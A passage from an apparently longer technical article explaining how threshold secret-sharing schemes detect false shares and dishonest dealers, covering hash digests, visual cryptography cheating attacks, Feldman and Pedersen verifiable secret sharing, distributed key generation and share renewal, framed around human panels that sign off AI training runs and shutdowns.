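| 4-of-7 | 1 | 3 |
| 5-of-9 | 2 | 4 |
| 5-of-5 | 0 | 0 |

Under a rule that requires everyone, such as 5-of-5, digests identify the saboteur but can't save the order.

If the secret is a signing key, the combiner has another way to recover it, because anybody can test a candidate key against the public key. The combiner can try each of the ten groups of three shares until one gives the right key, then check every submitted share against the correct polynomial to find the false ones. Cevallos and colleagues warn that the number of groups grows exponentially with n, but that hardly matters for a panel of five or nine. If every approver submits a share and the combiner can test as many candidates as it likes, a digest list adds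 little.

Digests are much more useful when only k approvers respond. The combiner then has no spare shares to compare, but it can still use the digests to identify each false share as it arrives and request a replacement. During a shutdown, this could save the time otherwise spent waiting for the rest of the panel.

### Checks that need no hash function

If someone found a way to break the hash function, false shares could pass the check. Some alternatives avoid this risk because their security, like the secrecy of Shamir's scheme, doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, but they require longer shares.

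Rabin and Ben-Or published a hash check in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* in 1989. To let approver 1 check approver 3's share s, the dealer picks two random numbers, y and a nonzero b, and computes c = s + by. Approver 3 gets y along with the share, and approver 1 gets b and c. Later approver 3 hands over s and y, and approver 1 accepts the share only if s + by equals c.

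With s = 10, b = 4 and y = 5, the sum is 30, so c = 13 modulo 17. To pass the check with a false share of 12, approver 3 would need to submit y = 13, because 12 + 4·13 = 64, which is also 13 modulo 17. But approver 3 doesn't know b, which could be any number from 1 to 16, so a guess at y succeeds one time in 16. With a 128-bit prime, the chance is negligible. Approver 1 learns nothing about the share from b and c, since every possible s fits them with some value of y.

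Every approver needs separate numbers for checking each colleague's share. For five approvers and a 128-bit prime, this adds about 1,500 bits to each share, compared with perhaps 256 for a salt. An outside combiner has no checking numbers, so it collects everyone's and accepts a share only if it matches the numbers from at least k approvers. The approvers must submit all their shares before anyone reveals the checking numbers. In a 3-of-5 scheme, two cheaters can confirm each other's shares but still need a third approver's confirmation. Cevallos and colleagues use much shorter checking numbers and compensate by ignoring confirmations from any approver whose own share has failed.

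In Brickell and Stinson's scheme, an honest participant can identify the cheaters with high probability even if all the other participants conspire. However, any k−1 conspirators can rule out a few candidate secrets.

Detecting a false share takes much less extra data if the check doesn't have to identify who sent it. Cramer and colleagues use an algebraic manipulation detection code, which the dealer applies to the secret before splitting it. In a simple version, which they credit to earlier researchers, the dealer picks a random x and shares three numbers: the secret s, x, and their product. A cheater who shifts s by 2 must also shift the product by 2x, and can't do that without knowing x. For a one-megabyte secret and a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of missing a manipulation, their best code adds fewer than 300 bits, where previous constructions added nearly two megabytes. A failed check shows only that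 somebody tampered with a share.

### Which failures the check catches

A hash check catches only one of the four failures, the invalid share. Approver 3's real share, 10, sent with the right salt, matches d₃ even if approver 3 took a bribe or a thief sent the share. If an approver withholds a share, the combiner has nothing to hash.

A public list can help people trying to corrupt an approver. A briber who is offered a share and its salt can hash them to confirm they are genuine before paying. Someone threatening an approver can check in the same way whether the approver has handed over a fake. Keeping the list inside the combiner would prevent these checks, but then nobody else could verify the combiner's accusations.

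## Share checks in visual and image secret sharing

The secret can also be a picture, in which case a false share can produce a forgery that looks as convincing as the real one. Such a forgery is harder to notice than a wrong key, which fails when someone tries to use it.

### One pixel on two transparencies

Moni Naor and Adi Shamir introduced visual cryptography in 1994. They asked whether two people could recover a picture just by laying one transparency over another, if neither transparency revealed anything by itself (Stinson 2003, *Doug Stinson's Visual Cryptography Page*).

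*Visual Cryptography & Threshold Schemes* explains why this looks impossible at first. A point that is black on one transparency will be black in the stack, because adding a second sheet can't remove ink from the first. Each transparency therefore seems to reveal some of the picture's black areas.

Naor and Shamir's solution was to split every pixel into two halves, called subpixels, and to change what counts as white. For each pixel, the dealer flips a coin and prints one of these patterns:

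| Secret pixel | Coin | Transparency 1 | Transparency 2 | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Heads | ■□ | ■□ | ■□ |
| White | Tails | □■ | □■ | □■ |
| Black | Heads | ■□ | □■ | ■■ |
| Black | Tails | □■ | ■□ | ■■ |

Each transparency has one black and one clear subpixel for each pixel, and the coin flip determines which comes first, so someone with only one transparency sees random noise, whatever the picture is. In the stack, a black pixel is completely black and a white pixel is half black, which looks gray from a distance. Naor and Shamir (1996), in *Visual Cryptography II*, call this loss of contrast a drawback of their original scheme and propose a different way of combining the transparencies to reduce it.

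*Cheating in Visual Cryptography* (Horng, Chen and Tsai, 2006) gives the example of two partners who keep jewels in a bank safe. The bank splits the password between two transparencies and gives one to each partner, so neither can open the safe alone. Higher thresholds are possible in theory, but Horng and colleagues consider aligning more than two transparencies impractical, so a 3-of-5 panel would need a computer to combine its shares.

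### Pixel values as numbers

Polynomial image sharing treats a picture as a list of numbers. In a grayscale picture, each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The dealer could split each number with Shamir's scheme, but every share would then be as large as the picture.

A more compact method, by Thien and Lin, replaces Shamir's random coefficients with more pixels. Suppose the threshold is three and three neighboring pixels have the values 120, 45 and 200. The dealer uses all three as coefficients, with the prime 251:

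f(x) = 120 + 45x + 200x² (mod 251)

This section calls people who only hold shares "custodians". The first three receive f(1) = 114, f(2) = 6 and f(3) = 47. Each custodian gets one number for every three pixels, so a share is a third the size of the picture. Any three custodians can recover the exact pixel values, except for brightness levels above 250, which need separate treatment.

The smaller shares protect the secret less well. Three pixels have about 16 million possible combinations of values, and two custodians who compare shares can reduce these to 251. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the two can often guess which of the 251 is right unless the dealer scrambles the picture first. If the secret were a signing key, they would learn two-thirds of the information in it. A panel that approves training runs should therefore use Shamir's original scheme, with its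 random coefficients.

### Forging a believable picture

In Tompa and Woll's attack, a cheater shifts a secret number by a chosen amount. Horng and colleagues showed that colluding custodians of a visual secret can replace the whole message with one of their own.

Their example is a 2-of-3 scheme with custodians named Alice, Bob and Carol. Each pixel now has three subpixels, one of which is black on each transparency. The black subpixel is in the same place on all three transparencies if the pixel is white, and in a different place on each if the pixel is black. Any two stacked transparencies therefore show one black subpixel out of three for a white pixel and two out of three for a black pixel.

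Alice and Bob want to deceive Carol, so they compare their transparencies. Wherever their black subpixels coincide, Carol's must be in the same place. Wherever they differ, Carol's must be in the one remaining place. They can work out Carol's entire transparency without seeing it, and then print new ones to suit:

| Change that the cheaters want | Alice's real share | Bob's real share | Carol's share | Alice's forged share | Bob's forged share |
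|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White to black | ■□□ | ■□□ | ■□□ | □■□ | □□■ |
| Black to white | ■□□ | □■□ | □□■ | □□■ | □□■ |

Alice and Bob copy the remaining pixels from their real shares. When Carol stacks her transparency with Alice's, she sees the forged message. If she is suspicious and tries Bob's instead, she sees it again. When Horng and colleagues carried out the attack, the forged message was clearly legible in both stacks.

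Carol can't spot the forgery by looking at the transparencies alone, because each pixel on a forged transparency still has one black and two clear subpixels. Keeping the scheme's settings secret doesn't help either, because the cheaters can scan their own transparencies and try different settings until a sensible picture appears.

Alice and Bob already hold enough shares to read the secret, so they learn nothing new from the attack, but it lets them control what Carol believes. She will discover a false password when it fails to open the safe, but she may follow a false instruction, which is the closest equivalent in image sharing to a plausible but wrong approval.

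*Image Authentication using Visual Cryptography* (Saranjame, 2017) describes how the attack could work in a hospital. Several doctors hold shares of a patient's brain scan, and enough of them conspire to recover it. They add a tumor to the scan of a healthy brain and make false shares to match. An honest colleague who uses those shares sees the tumor and may recommend treatment that the patient doesn't need.

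The hospital example uses random grids, a variant in which each share is the same size as the picture. In the 2-of-n version, all the shares have the same random color wherever the picture is white, and independent random colors wherever it is black. To darken a white pixel, the forger replaces the matching color with one chosen by a coin flip. Saranjame's method can only turn white pixels black, but this still lets the forger add false details to the picture.

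### Checking a transparency by eye

Horng and colleagues proposed two defenses. The first gives each custodian an extra transparency for testing the others' shares:

1. Carol chooses a logo and sends it secretly to the dealer.
2. The dealer prints a verification transparency for Carol, with a separate region for each of her colleagues.
3. When Alice offers her share, Carol lays the verification transparency over it. If the share is genuine, Carol's logo appears in Alice's region.
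4. If the logo is missing, Carol refuses the share. Otherwise she stacks it with her own share to read the secret.

Alice doesn't know the logo, so she can't design a forged share that displays it. But Carol's test covers only Alice's region, which would be half of the transparency with three custodians and equal regions. A forger who guessed where that region was could leave it unchanged and alter the rest.

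In the second defense, the dealer creates more shares than there are custodians, hands them out at random and destroys the spares. Custodians don't each need an extra transparency. With a 2-of-4 scheme and three custodians, Alice and Bob know two of the four possible positions for Carol's black subpixel, so they have to guess between the other two. In general, with l spare shares, their chance of guessing correctly is 1/(1 + l) for each black pixel they want to turn white. With one spare, their chance of getting 100 such pixels right is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. When Horng and colleagues tried the attack on this scheme, the forged message was no longer legible.

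White pixels remain vulnerable because the black subpixels still coincide there on every transparency, so a cheater could add ink to turn a P into a B. Horng and colleagues address this by including the message twice, the second time as a negative. Changing both copies consistently always requires turning some black pixels white. The second copy takes up more space, and the spare share reduces the contrast between black and white from one subpixel in three to one in four.

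Hu and Tzeng published another cheating-prevention scheme for visual cryptography in 2007, but *Comment on “Cheating Prevention in Visual Cryptography”* (Chen, Horng and Tsai, 2012) showed that cheaters could still defeat it and outlined an improvement.

### Comparing image shares with digests

A computer can compare a whole share with its digest, so it doesn't matter how small the forgery is or where the forger puts it. Saranjame's defense for the hospital uses a central server:

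1. The server creates the shares, sends them to the doctors and keeps a digest of each.
2. When Alice wants to send her share to Carol, she asks the server, which gives them a temporary encryption key.
3. Alice encrypts her share and sends it to Carol.
4. The server signs its stored digest of Alice's original share and sends that to Carol.
5. Carol checks the server's signature, computes the digest of the share she received and compares the two.

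If Alice has changed even one pixel, the digests differ and Carol does not reconstruct the scan. Saranjame describes this protocol without measuring its performance. The protocol's main weakness is the server, which handles every picture. Someone who took over the server could make a forged share pass the check.

The digests can instead be public, as in the basic digest list. *Secret Image Sharing Based Cheque Truncation System with Cheating Detection* (Sreela, Kumar and Binu, 2015) describes a system for Indian banks that packs all the digests into one published number. To illustrate with decimal digits, suppose that three shares have the digests 3, 5 and 8. The dealer writes them from right to left, separated by 1s, and publishes 81513.

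The combiner builds a similar number from the submitted shares, with zeros as spacers, and subtracts it from the published one. If the second custodian submits a false share with the digest 6, the result is 81513 − 80603 = 00910. The first, third and fifth digits from the right belong to the three custodians, and a zero means that the share is genuine. The second custodian's digit is 9, so that share is false. Subtracting 6 from 5 requires borrowing, and without the spacer this would change the third custodian's digit and make a genuine share look false.

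The packed number is longer than a plain list of the digests because each spacer takes up as much room as a digest. With five custodians and 256-bit digests, it takes 288 bytes instead of 160.

In Sreela and colleagues' system, a share can also pass a hash check and still leak the secret. One of their two sharing methods splits each pixel's eight bits alternately between two shares, with no randomness. One of these shares contains the most significant bit of every pixel, which shows whether the pixel is light or dark. Anyone holding that share could probably read the cheque without the other share.

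### Building the check into the picture

The dealer can also share a check value along with the picture, so that nobody has to store a separate list. *Efficient Secret Image Sharing Scheme with Authentication and Cheating Prevention* extends Thien and Lin's method in this way. The dealer calculates an authentication code from all the pixels, and the combiner recalculates it after reconstruction. One version computes the code with XOR, a bit comparison that is fast enough for small devices. Another uses a hash function, which is more secure because two changes can cancel out in an XOR code. Both versions leave the shares almost the same size as before.

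*An efficient cheating-detectable secret image sharing scheme with smaller share sizes* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that uses the singularity of a square matrix (whether its determinant is zero) instead of a hash. The check can detect up to k−1 colluding cheaters, and each share is only 1/k the size of the picture. Many earlier schemes needed larger shares to detect cheating.

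### Checks with and without the dealer

If two custodians' shares don't match, either custodian could be the cheater, but a dealer who kept some trustworthy information can tell which. *Fake and dishonest participant location scheme in secret image sharing* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes two levels of checking. The scheme can detect a fake participant, who has no share but pretends to be a custodian, without the dealer. It needs the dealer's help to identify a real custodian who submits a false share.

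*Public key based bidirectional shadow image authentication without pixel expansion* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a check when the dealer distributes the shares. Each custodian uses a private key to authenticate the share they receive. When the custodians return their shares, the dealer authenticates them with a secret key. Without the first check, a custodian who unknowingly received a damaged share could look like a cheater years later. Neither check makes the shares larger, but the second requires the dealer to be available and honest at recovery.

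*SISS‐CSA* (Bhat, Jinwala and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the custodians don't need the dealer at recovery. Any custodian can act as the combiner and identify each invalid share before combining the shares. The work grows in proportion to the size of the picture and the number of shares. For a color picture with a million pixels and three brightness values per pixel, a 3-of-5 combiner would process about nine million values.

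Bhat and colleagues also reduced the check data that each combiner stores by up to 48.71% compared with SHA-256. This could matter for a system that stores millions of small pictures, but it makes no practical difference for a panel of five approvers, whose SHA-256 digests total 160 bytes.

### Cheaters who already have the honest shares

No share check can keep the secret from a cheater who has already received k−1 honest shares, because the cheater can combine them with their own genuine share to recover it.

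*VSIS-RDPA* addresses this problem by requiring a secret key in addition to k shares. The dealer uses the key and the pixel values to construct a polynomial of degree k−2, then extends it to degree k−1 with values from a hash function and calculates the shares from the result. At recovery, the combiner reconstructs the polynomial and checks that it contains the right hash values before recovering the picture. A cheater who has k shares but not the key should not be able to recover the picture.

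For sign-off on AI systems, this would give whoever holds the key a veto, because k approvers could no longer act without the key. Having the approvers send their shares privately to a sealed combiner is simpler and creates no veto.

### How often a recent scheme catches tampering

In *From Noise to Meaning*, Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2026) measured how often their scheme detects several kinds of tampering. The scheme protects photographs used to train face-recognition systems. A trusted organization cuts each face into six patches, such as the nose and the left eye, and combines each patch with a random pattern. The pattern is one share and the result is another, and recovering the patch requires both. The organization then hides each share inside an ordinary-looking picture, such as a landscape or a chest X-ray, by changing the least significant bits of its pixels.

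Each of these cover pictures contains two checks. One is a salted SHA-256 digest of the hidden share, with its 256 bits scattered around the picture. It detects small changes to the hidden data. The other is a watermark, a faint pattern spread across the picture that records the share's number, its time of creation and part of the digest. It is meant to catch an attacker who replaces the whole picture with one that has its own valid digest. The combiner rejects a share if either check fails.

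| Change to the cover picture | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping 1% of bits at random | 99.97% | 0.02% |
| Flipping 5% of bits at random | 100% | 0.02% |
| Substituting another share | 100% | 0.01% |
| Cropping 10% at the border | 98.3% | 0.05% |
| JPEG compression at quality 70 | 95.2% | 0.10% |
| Alterations optimized to escape detection | 94.5% | 0.08% |
| Blurring | 91.8% | 0.15% |

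Muhammed and colleagues claim a detection rate above 99.9%, but they reached it only for bit flips and substitution. The lower rates for other alterations are surprising, because blurring or compressing an image nearly always changes the least significant bits, which hold the hidden share, and by the paper's own theorem the chance of missing such a change is 2⁻²⁵⁶. The 94.5% rate matters most for security, because a determined attacker would choose the alterations that are hardest to detect.

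The checks add 54 bytes to each share and take about 128 microseconds on a desktop computer, most of it spent reading the watermark. The cover picture adds far more data because it has to be several times larger than the share hidden in it.

Both checks depend on a master key, so anyone who steals it can make false shares that pass. A published list of digests needs no such key. If each digest also covers the approver's number, the list detects substitution without a watermark.

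### When an honest share fails the check

An exact hash check also rejects harmless changes. Messaging apps often compress pictures, and scanning a printed share introduces noise. The result may look identical to the original, but its digest is completely different. Sreela and colleagues could have tolerated mild changes by hashing the picture's general features, but they preferred to treat any change as cheating.

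The false positive rates in the table are of little use for this problem because Muhammed and colleagues count JPEG compression as an attack, so rejecting a share that an honest custodian's software had compressed would count as a success. But their two checks do help distinguish accidents from sabotage. They designed the watermark to survive moderate compression and slight resizing. The system asks for another copy if the watermark is valid but the digest doesn't match, and flags the share for a forensic investigation if the watermark is missing.

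Another approach is to hash only the hidden data and make that data hard to damage. Farhadi Sangdehi, Karimi and Khorzani (2025), in *A Secure and Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme Using Neural Steganography*, trained one neural network to hide shares in pictures and another to extract them after noise, blurring or compression. The combiner then checks each extracted share against a hash commitment. They report an average bit error rate of 0.0000 for extraction, which has to be this accurate because a single wrong bit would make the hash check fail.

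That result comes from a model trained on 5,000 pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. Hiding data also altered the pictures more than in Muhammed and colleagues' scheme. Farhadi Sangdehi and colleagues' pictures scored about 31 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the original, compared with about 42 for Muhammed and colleagues, who treat 40 as the level at which changes become invisible.

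The combiner can also repair damaged shares if they contain enough redundant information. *Robust Secret Image Sharing Against Malicious Shadow Images by Reusing Polynomial Coefficients* combines hash-based detection with error correction. The dealer uses some of the polynomial's coefficients more than once, so the combiner can recover values that tampering or noise has destroyed. More repetition allows more repairs but makes the shares larger.

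Approvers of training runs and shutdowns can avoid most of these difficulties by storing their shares as numbers. Ordinary file transfers preserve every bit of a 32-byte number, and messaging apps won't compress it as they would a photograph.

A forged share, whether a picture or a number, is detectable because the dealer created the original first. The logo on Carol's verification transparency, the hospital server's digest and the watermark in a cover picture all preserve some information about the original that a forged share can be compared with. If the hospital had shared the wrong patient's scan, the doctors' shares would all be genuine and would pass every check.

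## Verifiable secret sharing and the dishonest dealer

A digest list is only as honest as the dealer who publishes it. Suppose the dealer in the 3-of-5 example gives approvers 1, 2 and 3 their correct shares, but gives approver 4 the number 13 instead of 14 and approver 5 the number 12 instead of 11. The dealer then publishes the digests of the five shares as issued. Every share matches its digest, but the recovered secret now depends on who turns up:

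| Approvers | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered secret | 7 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

Only approvers 1, 2 and 3 can recover the working key, 7. The panel believes it has a 3-of-5 rule, but approvers 4 and 5 have no power and each of the others has a veto. If the key signs shutdown orders, someone who wants to block a shutdown has to corrupt only one approver instead of three.

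The panel could check for this by testing all ten groups in advance, but each test would reconstruct the key on a device that might keep a copy. The approvers need a way to verify that their shares are consistent without combining them.

### What verifiable secret sharing guarantees

In *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults* (1985), Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that an approver who receives a share from a dishonest dealer can't tell whether their point lies on the same curve as everyone else's. There may even be "no secret to speak of", because the dealer never settled on one. The paper introduced verifiable secret sharing as a solution.

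Verifiable secret sharing prevents this by giving a guarantee for each of its two phases, which Gennaro and Micali, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing as Secure Computation*, describe as follows:

1. In the sharing phase, the dealer commits to a single value, whatever any dishonest participants do. If the dealer is honest, that value is the dealer's secret.
2. In the reconstruction phase, all the honest participants recover that same value, again whatever the dishonest ones do.

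The scheme must also keep an honest dealer's secret hidden from any group smaller than the threshold. These guarantees assume a limit on the number of dishonest participants, which is two for a 3-of-5 panel.

The timing in the first guarantee matters. Gennaro and Micali note that even if all the honest participants end up with the same number, conspirators might still be able to choose that number during reconstruction.

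Chor and colleagues wanted verifiable sharing partly for votes in which nobody can react to anyone else's choice. If approvers publish encrypted votes and then reveal them one by one, the last approver can see the count and refuse to reveal. If each approver has first shared their vote verifiably, the others can reconstruct any vote that an approver refuses to reveal.

Their protocol required every participant to exchange messages with the dealer, and its computing time grew exponentially with the number of cheaters it could withstand. The computing time would be trivial for a panel of five, but the exchanges are inconvenient.

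### Feldman's check

Feldman's *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1987) removed the exchanges. The dealer publishes a few numbers, and each approver uses them to check their own share. The example below follows the simplified version in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues.

The scheme uses powers of a public number g modulo a second prime. In the example, g is 64 and the second prime is 103. Since 64¹⁷ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 103, the powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-17 arithmetic as the shares.

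Raising 64 to a known power is easy, but no one knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover the exponent from the result when the numbers are large enough. Recovering the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. A real system would use a second prime of at least 2,048 bits.

The dealer's polynomial is still 7 + 3x + 5x². The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient:

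64⁷ = 34, 64³ = 9, 64⁵ = 93 (mod 103)

Approver 3's share should equal 7 + 3·3 + 5·9. Approver 3 doesn't know the coefficients, but multiplying powers of 64 adds their exponents, so the commitments are enough to calculate what 64 raised to the correct share must be:

34 · 9³ · 93⁹ = 100 (mod 103)

Approver 3 then raises 64 to the share they received. The correct share passes because 64¹⁰ is also 100, while a false share of 12 gives 72 and fails.

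The approvers would now catch the dishonest dealer on the day the shares went out. Approver 4's share of 13 gives 76, but the commitments require 23. Approver 5's share of 12 gives 72 instead of 14. Different commitments wouldn't help the dealer. Three commitments determine one polynomial of degree two or lower, and no such polynomial passes through all five issued shares, so at least one approver would always find a mismatch.

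Approvers should also count the commitments, because a dealer who publishes four could be using a cubic polynomial, which takes four approvers to recover. They should confirm that they all have the same list, since the dealer could otherwise send approvers 4 and 5 a different one whose commitments match their false shares. Feldman's scheme assumes a broadcast channel for this reason. Five approvers could compare a digest of the list on a call.

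If an approver complains that a share has failed, the others don't know whether the dealer or the approver is lying. The dealer could publish the disputed share so that everyone can check it, but if it passes, anyone needs only two more shares to recover the secret. A small panel could instead discard all the shares and start again with a new secret, although a dishonest approver could keep complaining to delay the setup.

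When the approvers later submit their shares, the combiner can check them against the same three commitments, so it doesn't need a digest list.

The first commitment, 34, reveals some information about the secret. If the secret were short, anyone could test guesses against the commitment, as with an unsalted digest. Feldman avoids this by hiding a short secret inside a longer random number. Herzberg and colleagues consider the leak acceptable if the value is public anyway, as it is for a common type of signing key, whose public key is g raised to the power of the private key. In that case the leak is useful, because approvers can compare 34 with the public key in the cluster's hardware to confirm that their shares will recover the private key whose signatures the machines accept, which they can't confirm with a digest list.

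### What a passed check proves

If approver 3 submits a number that passes Feldman's check, that number is the value at x = 3 of the polynomial the dealer committed to. This holds even if the dealer has unlimited computing power, because only one exponent from 0 to 16 gives 100.

As with a digest match, the equation doesn't depend on who submitted the number or why. The check also can't detect a dealer who issues five consistent shares but keeps a copy of the secret, 7, to use alone.

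### Pedersen's scheme

Feldman's commitments keep the secret hidden only while discrete logarithms remain hard to compute. Someone who stores the commitments today could recover the secret if a fast method for computing these logarithms appeared 20 years from now. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) removes this risk by mixing a second random number into each commitment.

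The dealer needs a second public base, h, and a second random polynomial. Let h be 13 and the second polynomial be 6 + 5x + 6x². Each commitment now covers one coefficient from each polynomial:

64⁷ · 13⁶ = 61, 64³ · 13⁵ = 8, 64⁵ · 13⁶ = 79 (mod 103)

Approver 3 receives 10 from the first polynomial and 7 from the second, so shares are twice as long as in Feldman's scheme. The check has the same form as before. Both 64¹⁰ · 13⁷ and 61 · 8³ · 79⁹ equal 30, so approver 3 accepts.

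The commitment 61 no longer identifies the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one second number that gives 61. For example, a secret of 7 fits with a second number of 6, and a secret of 9 fits with a second number of 10. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an attacker choose between the possible secrets. As in Shamir's scheme, k−1 conspirators learn nothing about the secret.

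A dealer who knows which power of g equals h can cheat. In the example, a dealer who knows that 13 is 64⁸ can replace approver 4's correct pair, 14 and 3, with 13 and 1, and the false pair will pass. Pedersen therefore requires that nobody know the exponent connecting the two bases, and suggests that a trusted center or a joint coin-flipping procedure choose them. An approver who learned the exponent could also submit a false share that passes, so the exponent must stay unknown until reconstruction.

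Pedersen describes the two schemes as dual to each other. If someone learns to compute discrete logarithms, Feldman's scheme loses secrecy but still guarantees consistent shares, while Pedersen's keeps secrecy but loses that guarantee.

No scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can both reject every false share and hide the secret from fewer than k approvers with unlimited computing power. If false shares never passed, two approvers in a 3-of-5 scheme could try every possible third share until one passed, and that share would give them the real secret.

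Pedersen's extra protection adds little for the kind of signing key described above. The public key already reveals g raised to the power of the secret, so anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could recover the private key whichever scheme the dealer used. The protection helps more when the secret decrypts the cluster's credentials and has no public key.

Feldman proposed a way to avoid relying on the difficulty of a single mathematical problem. The dealer splits the secret into two random-looking parts that are useless separately, then shares each part using a different type of encryption. An attacker has to break both types to learn the secret, although a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break all the types Feldman considered.

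Some newer schemes use only hash functions, which may withstand quantum computers. They repair the digest list by adding a second random polynomial, r(x):

1. The dealer publishes a digest for each approver i that covers f(i), r(i) and a salt.
2. A hash of the whole list produces a number d, which the dealer can't choose freely.
3. The dealer publishes the coefficients of z(x) = r(x) + d·f(x).
4. Approver i, who has f(i) and the salt, calculates r(i) as z(i) − d·f(i) and checks the digest.

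The approvers also confirm that z has degree k−1 or lower. If the shares don't fit a single polynomial of that degree, at most one value of d lets the dealer pass every check. With a prime of 17, the dealer could change the salts and try again until that value came up, but with a 256-bit prime this would take too many tries to be feasible. The random polynomial r keeps z from revealing f.

### Letting outsiders check

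In Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes, approvers can check their own shares but must rely on their colleagues to report whether the other shares passed. Stadler's *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1996) proposed schemes that let anyone check all the shares without seeing them. Stadler credits Chor and colleagues' original protocol with the same property, which later schemes had lost.

*A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme* (Schoenmakers, 1999) gives a more efficient version. Each approver registers a public key. The dealer publishes Feldman's commitments, each share encrypted with its recipient's public key, and a proof that each encrypted share contains the exponent that the commitments require. An auditor or a journalist can verify all of this. For a 3-of-5 panel, the whole record consists of eight group elements (numbers like 34 and 9) and six shorter numbers.

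Since everyone can see whether approver 4's encrypted share is valid, approver 4 can't falsely accuse the dealer of sending a bad one. Schoenmakers also requires approvers to prove, when they submit their shares, that they decrypted them correctly, so outsiders can check the reconstruction as well as the distribution.

The encrypted shares are public, which is a disadvantage because anyone can store them and decrypt them later if the encryption fails. The secret therefore lacks the permanent protection of Pedersen's scheme. Schoenmakers's version also recovers a public number raised to a secret exponent, not the exponent itself. That is suitable for unlocking encrypted credentials, but it doesn't directly provide the kind of signing key that Feldman's commitments suit.

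### Making a key without a dealer

Consistent shares are little comfort if the dealer has kept the key. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having the approvers create the key together. In Pedersen's method, each approver does the following:

1. Choose a random number and share it verifiably with the whole panel, signing each share.
2. Check the shares received from the others. If one is false, publish it with its signature, which shows who sent it.
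3. Add up the valid shares. The total is the approver's share of the final secret.

The secret is the sum of the five random numbers modulo 17. If the approvers choose 4, 11, 6, 15 and 5, the sum is 41 and the secret is 7. Nobody calculates that sum, but with Feldman's commitments the approvers can still work out the public key by multiplying the five public values 61, 14, 81, 30 and 93, which gives 34 modulo 103. As long as one approver chooses at random and no more than two of the others conspire, every possible secret is equally likely.

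That last guarantee fails if the approvers use Feldman's commitments and can still disqualify someone after seeing the commitments. Two conspirators could calculate the public key with and without one of their own contributions, then use a complaint to remove that contribution if they preferred the key without it. If they wanted an even public key, for example, they would get one about three times in four instead of half the time. A later protocol prevents this by using Pedersen's commitments first and revealing the values needed for the public key only after the list of contributors is final.

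This bias doesn't necessarily make the key unsafe. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, showed that Pedersen's simpler method is secure enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, which let k approvers sign together without reconstructing the key. *SoK* (2025), a review of distributed key generation, finds that versions based on discrete logarithms are especially widely used.

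### Making stolen shares useless

To defend against gradual theft, Shamir proposed that the dealer issue new shares of the same secret. A panel that set up its shares without a dealer won't want to bring one in every year to do this. Herzberg and colleagues showed how the approvers can renew their shares themselves, a method they call proactive secret sharing.

Each approver chooses a random polynomial whose constant term is zero and privately sends each colleague its value at that colleague's position. Everyone adds the values they receive to their old share and then erases the old share. Suppose that the five polynomials add up to x + 6x²:

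| Approver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Amount added | 7 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 2 |
| New share (mod 17) | 5 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 13 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 4x + 11x², so the secret is still 7. Approvers 1, 2 and 3 recover it as 3·5 − 3·8 + 16. A thief who took approver 1's share before the renewal and shares 2 and 3 afterwards would get 3·15 − 3·8 + 16 = 37, which is 3 modulo 17.

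With Feldman's commitments, everyone can check that the renewal hasn't changed the secret. The commitments to x + 6x² are 64 and 81. Multiplying the old commitments, 9 and 93, by these gives 61 and 14, and the first commitment remains 34. The public key in the chips doesn't have to change, which is essential if nobody can replace it. The panel also doesn't need to trust anyone to publish a new digest list, because anyone can calculate the new commitments from the old ones.

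Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the shares are renewed weekly, a thief has one week to collect enough of them instead of five years. The full protocol also lets honest participants restore another participant's lost or damaged share without learning it.

Renewal fails if approvers keep their old shares where a thief can find them, or if the thief still controls an approver's computer and receives the new share. A thief who has stolen an approver's communication key can impersonate that approver during later renewals, so Herzberg and colleagues renew those keys too. Renewal also doesn't protect against someone who has already seen the whole secret, since the secret stays the same.

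### When rival governments hold the shares

If several governments must license training runs, distributed key generation matters most. None of them is likely to let a rival act as dealer, and verifying the rival's shares wouldn't show whether it had kept the key. With distributed generation, a government that properly chooses its own contribution knows that no group smaller than the threshold has the key.

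Shares also need periodic renewal, because intelligence agencies can spend years trying to steal them. Governments can't verify that their rivals have erased old shares, but those shares do no harm unless somebody can collect k from the same period.

Public verification would help settle disputes. If a government tried to derail an agreement by falsely claiming that it had received a bad share, the others could use the public record to refute it. However, the governments' agencies could store the encrypted shares until they found a way to decrypt them. Governments that already have secure private channels may prefer to use Pedersen's scheme and settle complaints by starting again.

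The five governments also need to consider how many of them might conspire. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three allied governments can recover the key whatever scheme they use. If all five must agree, the scheme should remain secure even when four conspire, but most work on verifiable secret sharing assumes an honest majority. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* provides a version without that assumption and supports public verification, share renewal and adding participants. An honest majority normally ensures that a corrupt recipient can't stop an honest dealer from sharing a secret. Without that majority, a single government may be able to block the setup, but if all five must agree, it could block every later order anyway.

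## Why a valid share does not show a sound judgement

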